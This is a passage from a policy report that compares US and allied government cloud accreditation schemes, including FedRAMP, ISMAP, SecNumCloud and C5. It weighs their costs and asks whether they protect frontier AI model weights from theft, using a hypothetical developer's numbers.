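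If the startup keeps 30 cents of each dollar as profit, it needs $7.5 million in government sales to recover the initial $2.25 million, plus another $3.3 million in sales each year to cover monitoring. It would have to more than double its business to recover these costs. An investor would probably advise it to sell to private companies first.

Because authorization takes money and time, large vendors that already have certification face less competition for federal work. MITRE (2024), a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, warned that the rising costs of assessment and authorization were limiting innovation and competition. According to FedTech, FedRAMP security director Nicole Thompson said at a 2026 conference that the program wants startups to treat the government as one of their first customers instead of waiting until they have enough capital.

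### Renting a place on an accredited platform

A small company can avoid much of the expense by running its product on a platform that is already certified. Presage Technologies, which makes software that measures vital signs without touching the patient, completed the FedRAMP process in 62 days after partnering with Knox Systems, which hosts other vendors' products in its certified cloud (Jamison 2026, *Presage, Knox Gain FedRAMP Authorization for Vital Sign Tech*). This is a single success that both companies had reason to publicize, so it is weak evidence of how long the process usually takes.

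FedRAMP's rules also favor companies that rent their infrastructure. FedRAMP designed its 20x path for services built on certified infrastructure, while a company that runs its own has to use Rev5, which FedRAMP says takes significantly more time and effort. A developer with its own data centers might therefore put its government service in another company's cloud to qualify for 20x.

The effect of renting a platform on the security of model weights depends on the product. Many startups build on another company's model and hold no weights. A startup that trained its own model has to place a copy on the rented platform, where the host's administrators and security tools protect it. That copy may well be safer there than on the startup's own servers. But the original stays wherever the startup trained it, and the startup doesn't have to spend what it saves by renting on protecting the original.

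Renting also puts many developers' weights on the same few platforms. If 20 startups used one platform, an intruder who gained full control of it could copy all 20 startups' models. The platform's owner can afford better protection than any single tenant, but the platform is also a more attractive target.

Small companies can own such platforms too. According to MeriTalk, GSA made a OneGov agreement with US AI, a small Maryland business whose FedRAMP High platform lets agencies run approved AI models of their choice. An agency using such a platform may deal with one company while another supplies the model. Since November 2026, FedRAMP's public marketplace has listed the outside resources within a service's assessment scope and how the vendor uses each one, according to the program's changelog (FedRAMP 2026). An agency could use the list to learn who runs the model, but not where the developer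 keeps other copies of it.

### Speed and strictness

A stricter authorization process can improve security more at each seller that passes, but it takes more money and time, so fewer sellers pass. Suppose ten developers each have a 10 percent chance of having their model weights stolen in a given year, so that one theft is expected. An easy requirement that all ten met, and that cut each developer's risk to 9 percent, would reduce the expected number of thefts to 0.9. If a strict requirement cut the risk to 4 percent but only three developers accepted it, and the other seven stayed at 10 percent, the expected number would be 0.82.

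The strict requirement is slightly better here, and it would be much better if those three developers had the most valuable models. That is fairly likely, because the largest developers can most easily afford to comply. But if the developer with the best model refused, the department would lose the product it most wanted, and the theft of that model, which would matter most, would be no less likely.

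FedRAMP sped up its reviews in 2025 partly by reassigning staff and narrowing the task. At the end of 2024, fewer than 20 of its more than 80 staff worked on assessments, and it then moved almost everyone to that work, according to Federal News Network's *FedRAMP putting final pieces in place for major modernization effort* (2026). With its board's approval, reviewers concentrated on giving agencies enough information to make a decision, instead of trying to eliminate all risk. FedRAMP made clearing the backlog its top priority in December 2024, the same month it approved Microsoft's GCC High despite the gaps in its evidence.

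20x then removed the sponsor, the long written descriptions and the control-by-control list. It kept the independent assessor for every class above A, and each agency still makes its own decision about risk. None of the parts it removed protected a developer's training environment. But the sponsor could negotiate with the vendor before certification, and might have asked about the weights. Under 20x, the vendor may already be certified when the first agency negotiates with it.

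In December 2025, FedRAMP's director told its board that the White House budget office expected agencies to adopt AI tools rapidly. FedRAMP planned to assess the first three priority AI services itself, which FedRAMP (2025) said it had never done before. This removes the problem of vendors paying their own assessors, but the same office must then test each service, certify it and meet the deadline.

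In July 2026, the VA told vendors that they didn't need an existing FedRAMP certification to win a cloud contract (Edwards 2026, *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids*). A startup can therefore wait until it has a customer before paying for certification. But the VA may find it harder to hold a supplier to strict security requirements after choosing it.

### Whether automation can be cheaper and stronger

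Supporters of 20x reply that automated evidence avoids this choice, because frequent software checks cost little and catch mistakes sooner than a yearly review. Davies made a similar point about CMMC, saying that compliance at one point in time isn't the same as security.

20x does seem to save the government money. According to MeriTalk's *FedRAMP Director Details New Cybersecurity Service, 20x Expansion*, Director Pete Waterman said that FedRAMP spent $1 million, a tenth of its budget, carrying out a couple of Rev5 certifications without a sponsoring agency. If he meant $1 million for two, 100 a year would cost $50 million, five times the budget. He said that 20x needs a smaller team, but that the team still has to grow.

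There is much less evidence that 20x is stronger. FedRAMP concluded from the first pilot that the method improved "confidence and overall security", but its recap has no data on breaches or missed weaknesses. FedRAMP received 26 complete packages, finished reviewing only 13 during the pilot, and found that the approaches ranged from excellent to "terribly confusing". After the second pilot, it reported that vendors could fit automated tests into their existing tools, but that assessors weren't sure how deeply to test. A fair comparison would have assessors examine the same service under both methods, with some weaknesses planted in it, and count how many they found with each.

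Automation could still make a condition on weights affordable. Each day, a program could count the accounts that can read the weights on Marlow's research cluster and measure how much data leaves the cluster. Both numbers are directly relevant to theft, and the checks would cost little to repeat once Marlow had built them. Most of the expense would come from acting on the results, by taking access away from researchers who are used to having it.

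### The price of SL4 and SL5

No one appears to have published a dollar estimate for SL4 or SL5, but RAND's staffing benchmark allows a rough minimum for SL4. At $250,000 a person, a security team of 100 would cost $25 million a year, or 25 times the 2016 figure for FedRAMP monitoring. That excludes secure buildings, special hardware and screening, though a large developer would already employ some of the team.

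A developer with $67.2 billion in revenue could easily pay $25 million, but the sale might not justify the expense. At a profit of 30 cents on the dollar, Marlow would need about $83 million a year in government sales to cover the team. A department that paid $100 million a year would just about justify the expense, but one that paid $2 million would not.

Slower research could cost far more than the security team. Suppose Marlow spends $3 billion a year on research, and the SL4 limits on access and output make that research 5 percent less productive. Marlow would lose $150 million a year in research value and need another $500 million in government sales to make up for it. A developer choosing which SL4 measures to resist would therefore probably accept the guards and the larger security team, and fight the limits on what its researchers can copy.

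## Accreditation schemes in allied countries

A developer with FedRAMP certification may still have to satisfy a separate scheme in each allied country whose government it wants to supply. OpenAI's July 2026 compliance list includes US programs and international standards but no allied government's scheme. The company may hold unlisted accreditations, and allied governments can also get its models through a cloud company's accredited service.

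| Scheme | Legal force | Assessor | Tiers | Scope | Frontier AI services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia: IRAP | Usual condition of government purchases | Government-endorsed assessor | OFFICIAL to TOP SECRET | The system under assessment | Unclear |
| UK: cloud security principles | Guidance | The vendor explains, the buyer judges | None | The service | No certificate exists |
| UK: Cyber Essentials | Condition of some central government contracts | Certification body | Basic and Plus | The whole organization or a separate part | Unclear |
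| Canada: cloud assessment | Government policy | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | By sensitivity of the data | The service | Unclear |
| Germany: C5 | Non-binding, but mandatory in health care | Independent auditor | Type 1 (design) and Type 2 (operation over time) | The service | Unclear |
| France: SecNumCloud | Mandatory for sensitive state data | The national cybersecurity agency decides, using evaluation reports | One | A named service | Mistral models on a qualified cloud |
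| Japan: ISMAP | Default for confidential government information | Approved auditor | Standard and low-impact | What the provider declares, which can leave out models | Claude, Gemini and GPT models on registered clouds (October 2025) |
| South Korea: CSAP | Condition of public-sector sales | Korea Internet & Security Agency | Low, medium, high | The service | Unclear |
| EU: EUCS | Not yet in force | Accredited bodies (planned) | Basic, substantial, high (draft) | The service | None |

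Most of these schemes start from the customer's data and the service that handles it, as FedRAMP does. Canada takes most of its controls from the same NIST catalog that FedRAMP uses. If Marlow sold its chatbot to a ministry in any of these countries, an assessor would normally examine the servers that run the chatbot for the ministry, not the cluster where Marlow trained the model.

Cyber Essentials is a partial exception because it certifies organizations. If Marlow certified the whole company, its research cluster would probably be in scope, but Marlow could instead certify only a separately managed part of the company. Even if the cluster were in scope, none of the scheme's five controls limits how many researchers can copy the weights.

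Australia's Infosec Registered Assessors Program (IRAP) leaves more to judgment. An assessor endorsed by the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber and signals intelligence agency, compares a system with the government's Information Security Manual, according to IT Brief Australia. Thomson Reuters' *HighQ is IRAP assessed against PROTECTED classification level controls* describes PROTECTED as the highest level at which assessors typically examine commercial clouds. The assessor reports the remaining risks and suggests ways to reduce them, and Salesforce's *IRAP PROTECTED-level collaboration platforms* stresses that the outcome isn't a pass or a fail. An assessor could therefore report the possible theft of model weights, but only as a risk to the system under review.

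Australian agencies also use AI for less sensitive work. Startup Daily reported that new government guidance encouraged staff to use public tools such as ChatGPT with information up to the OFFICIAL level. The guidance appeared in the same week that a government contract with OpenAI became public.

### Japan's rule on individual models

Japan explicitly allows a cloud platform to be accredited without the other companies' AI models that run on it. Ministries that buy cloud services for confidential information must normally choose from those registered under ISMAP, the government's cloud assessment program. In a June 2026 guideline on generative AI, most of which took effect on 1 September, the Digital Agency (2026) says that when a cloud company runs another company's model on its own platform, the AI service normally counts as meeting ISMAP's requirements if the platform is registered and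 its security functions cover the data that the model handles. The guideline states that "it is not necessary to include the individual generative AI models" (translated), and the models don't need their own registration either. According to a March outline by the Digital Agency (2026), this wording comes from an explanation on the ISMAP website.

The rule makes sense for protecting a ministry's files, since the platform controls who can read them whichever model is running. It also lets a cloud company add new models quickly. But a developer that supplies its model through a cloud platform never has to show an ISMAP auditor how it stores the weights, either in Japan or in its own country.

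Under the guideline, officials should obtain information about a model and its architecture and, within reason, about its training data and methods, but they are supposed to use it to assess the ministry's own risks. The test for high-risk uses has a similar purpose. It considers how much harm a wrong answer could do, who will use the system, and whether an official will check the output. A model that a foreign state badly wanted to steal could still count as low-risk if ministry staff used it only to draft internal notes.

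Other Japanese buyers can be stricter. Nara City's *AI総合案内に係る情報提供依頼書の質問に対する回答*, which answers vendors' questions about a planned AI help service, calls for ISMAP registration of the language-model service itself, not just the underlying cloud. The city would also accept evidence of equivalent security, such as certification under an international cloud standard. But a certificate for the language-model service wouldn't necessarily cover the developer's research cluster.

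### France's protection from foreign law

Of these schemes, SecNumCloud has the strictest rules about who runs the service. Since a decree in April 2026, French law has required SecNumCloud-qualified services for sensitive state data, according to Compare the Cloud's *OVHcloud Earns France's Top Security Certification for Its Public Cloud Platform*. The rules are meant to keep that data beyond the reach of laws outside the EU, such as the US law that can compel an American cloud company to hand over data it holds abroad. The provider must store customer data in the EU, and no single non-EU company may own more than 24 percent of its shares, nor all non-EU companies together more than 39 percent.

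A US developer therefore can't qualify for French accreditation just by opening a data center in Paris. S3NS, which offers Google's cloud technology in France, solves this problem because the French defense company Thales controls it and Google is a minority partner. Patience (2026), in *S3NS & Sovereignty*, counts 276 requirements that S3NS had to meet and reports that S3NS plans to add foundations for Vertex AI, Google's platform for AI models. The qualification decision by ANSSI (2025), the national cybersecurity agency, covers one named service and its infrastructure, platform and container offerings, but not Google's own training clusters.

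Even a French developer may have to put its weights on another company's servers. Mistral, France's leading AI developer, supplies models to Outscale, a qualified cloud owned by the software company Dassault Systèmes. Deun's *OUTSCALE enriches its offering with Mistral Embed & Mistral Medium* announced two of these models on Outscale, and Dassault Systèmes' *A New Era of Sovereign AI* (2025) also announced Mistral's enterprise assistant and development platform there.

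SecNumCloud is designed to protect customers' data, which could include a developer's weights if the developer were the customer. If Marlow rented a qualified cloud to train its models, the cloud company would have to protect the weights like any other customer's files. But a French ministry that buys Marlow's chatbot requires a qualified cloud only for the service it uses, not for training.

### Germany's criteria and private auditors

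Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) sets criteria for cloud security, and private auditors check providers against them. In April 2026 it published a new edition of its cloud catalog, C5, which applies to audits that start from June 2027. Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security published Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5):2026* lists 168 criteria, including new ones for separating customers and for confidential computing. The catalog isn't binding by itself, but other rules and buyers can require it. Rödl & Partner (2025) reports that since July 2025, health care has required a Type 2 attestation, which tests whether controls work over a period of time. According to heise online's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more*, C5 is often decisive for banks and government agencies too.

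The BSI also has a separate catalog for AI cloud services, AIC4. It comes closer to covering the training environment because it includes tests of the training process, though mainly against manipulation rather than theft. BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* explains that the office doesn't choose the auditors, take part in audits or receive the reports, and it urges customers to analyze the reports carefully themselves. If Marlow's auditor found that 300 researchers could copy the weights, Marlow and the customers it showed the report to might be the only ones who knew.

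In late April the BSI added C3A, a non-binding set of criteria for a customer's independence from its cloud provider. A service must meet C5 to be eligible for C3A. According to cloudmagazin (2026), C3A is meant to show whether customers can control their data and processes "even if the relationship sours". CISPE, a European cloud association, objects that C3A doesn't protect customers from US law and strengthens their dependence on the largest technology companies, as heise online's *Criticism of BSI framework* reports.

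### How local hosting adds copies

Governments have good reasons to want local control. Japan's guideline warns officials that foreign authorities may censor or seize data on servers in their country. A developer that places its weights in a customer's country takes on the same risk, because that country's courts, police and intelligence agencies can gain access to the building.

The number of extra copies of a model depends on what the buyer demands. Japan's ISMAP by itself may add none. Hamamoto (2026), in *ISMAP Never Says "Keep the Data in Japan"*, searched the 45 pages of its control standard and found no requirement to keep data in the country, only duties such as telling customers which countries may hold it. Microsoft lists more than 40 Azure regions in its ISMAP scope, only two of them in Japan. But Japan's shared government cloud keeps AI processing in the country, according to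 slides by the Digital Agency (2025). In October 2025 its users could choose Claude on Amazon's cloud, Gemini on Google's or GPT-4o on Microsoft's. These companies may serve private Japanese customers from the same copies. Oracle's cloud offered Llama and gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download, so extra copies of those models give a thief nothing new.

A rule like France's is more likely to add a copy because it requires a separate operator as well as a local site. Suppose Marlow starts with the three copies from the earlier example, including one certified for the US government, and then agrees to sell through separate local operators in four allied countries.

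| Yearly risk at each of the four new sites | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|
| No new sites | 15.4% |
| 0.5% | 17.0% |
| 1% | 18.7% |
| 3% | 25.1% |

As before, this assumes that thefts are independent. Even if every new site were as safe as the US government cloud, with a 1 percent risk of theft, Marlow would have to cut the risk at its research cluster from 10 percent to about 6.3 percent to bring its overall risk back to the original level. The new sites also add four groups of administrators whom Marlow didn't hire and can't vet.

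Supporters of sovereign hosting can reply that a qualified local site may be much safer than the one it replaces. If Marlow moved its European commercial customers to the French operator and closed a weaker data center, it would have the same number of copies and a lower total risk. That benefit depends on closing the old site, but developers usually want to keep serving ordinary customers from the cheapest hardware.

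Confidential computing could also make the new copies harder to steal. Marlow would encrypt the weights before sending them to France, and a server that Marlow controls would release the key only into the protected area of a verified chip. The operator's staff would have only the encrypted file. The protection is incomplete because the operator houses the hardware and could physically open it.

This arrangement also conflicts with what the French or German government wants. If Marlow controls the key, it can stop the service by refusing to release it, perhaps on orders from Washington. Giving the local operator control would let the service survive a dispute, but the operator could then decrypt the weights. As a compromise, Marlow could release a key that lasts for a year, so that a quarrel or court order would not stop the service overnight, but someone who broke into the protected area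 during that year could still take the model.

### What a US certificate saves abroad

Under mutual recognition, governments accept each other's certificates instead of repeating the assessment. Texas does something similar by accepting FedRAMP certification for its own program, TX-RAMP. OpenAI's two government products appear under both programs.

Even without recognition, a vendor saves money in the second country because it has already built most of the controls. Engineering made up about half of the 2016 cost estimate for FedRAMP, and Marlow could reuse much of that work in Canada or Australia at little extra cost. Recognition would mainly save it from paying again for the documents and the assessor, a saving that matters more to a startup than to a frontier developer.

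Recognition works best between schemes that have similar requirements. Germany based C5:2026 partly on the "substantial" level of the draft EU scheme, so a C5 audit should be useful evidence if that scheme is ever finished. A US certificate would help much less with SecNumCloud, which has ownership requirements that a provider cannot meet through good security. Some national conditions also conflict. The Defense Department requires US persons to run its IL5 services, while France wants European control, so one operator could hardly satisfy both.

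Recognition could spread weak protection of model weights as easily as strong protection. If allied governments all accepted FedRAMP's result, they would also accept its scope rule, which leaves Marlow's research cluster out of the assessment. But one condition on weights in the shared requirements would apply in every participating country.

### Allied governments as joint buyers

Governments could offer a developer more by buying together. Suppose six of them each pay Marlow $100 million a year. At the same profit margin as before, each sale would justify up to $30 million a year in extra security spending, and all six would justify up to $180 million. The SL4 security team and slower research in the earlier example would cost Marlow about $175 million a year, so it would take all six sales to make those measures worth accepting.

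A condition on the research cluster comes out better in the calculation because Marlow has to secure the cluster only once for all six buyers. When each government asks for its own hosting site instead, Marlow pays for six sites, and each site protects only the copy inside it.

Every government benefits from a safer research cluster whether or not it helped to demand one, so each has a reason to let the others bargain and then buy on less demanding security terms. The United States might also refuse to let foreign inspectors into the training systems of a leading American company. Its allies would then have to trust an American accreditor's report, which may be hard for governments that adopted sovereignty rules to avoid depending on the United States. France might also prefer to spend its money on Mistral, a French developer.

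It isn't clear whether any group of allied governments has proposed a joint purchasing condition on the security of model weights since 2025. They could start from the G7's 2023 code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which Japan's guideline cites as background. Under the code, companies should invest in security throughout a model's life, for example by securing its weights. The code is voluntary and has no numerical requirements. To turn it into a contract term, governments would have to agree on details such as how many people may copy the weights and who may inspect the computing cluster.
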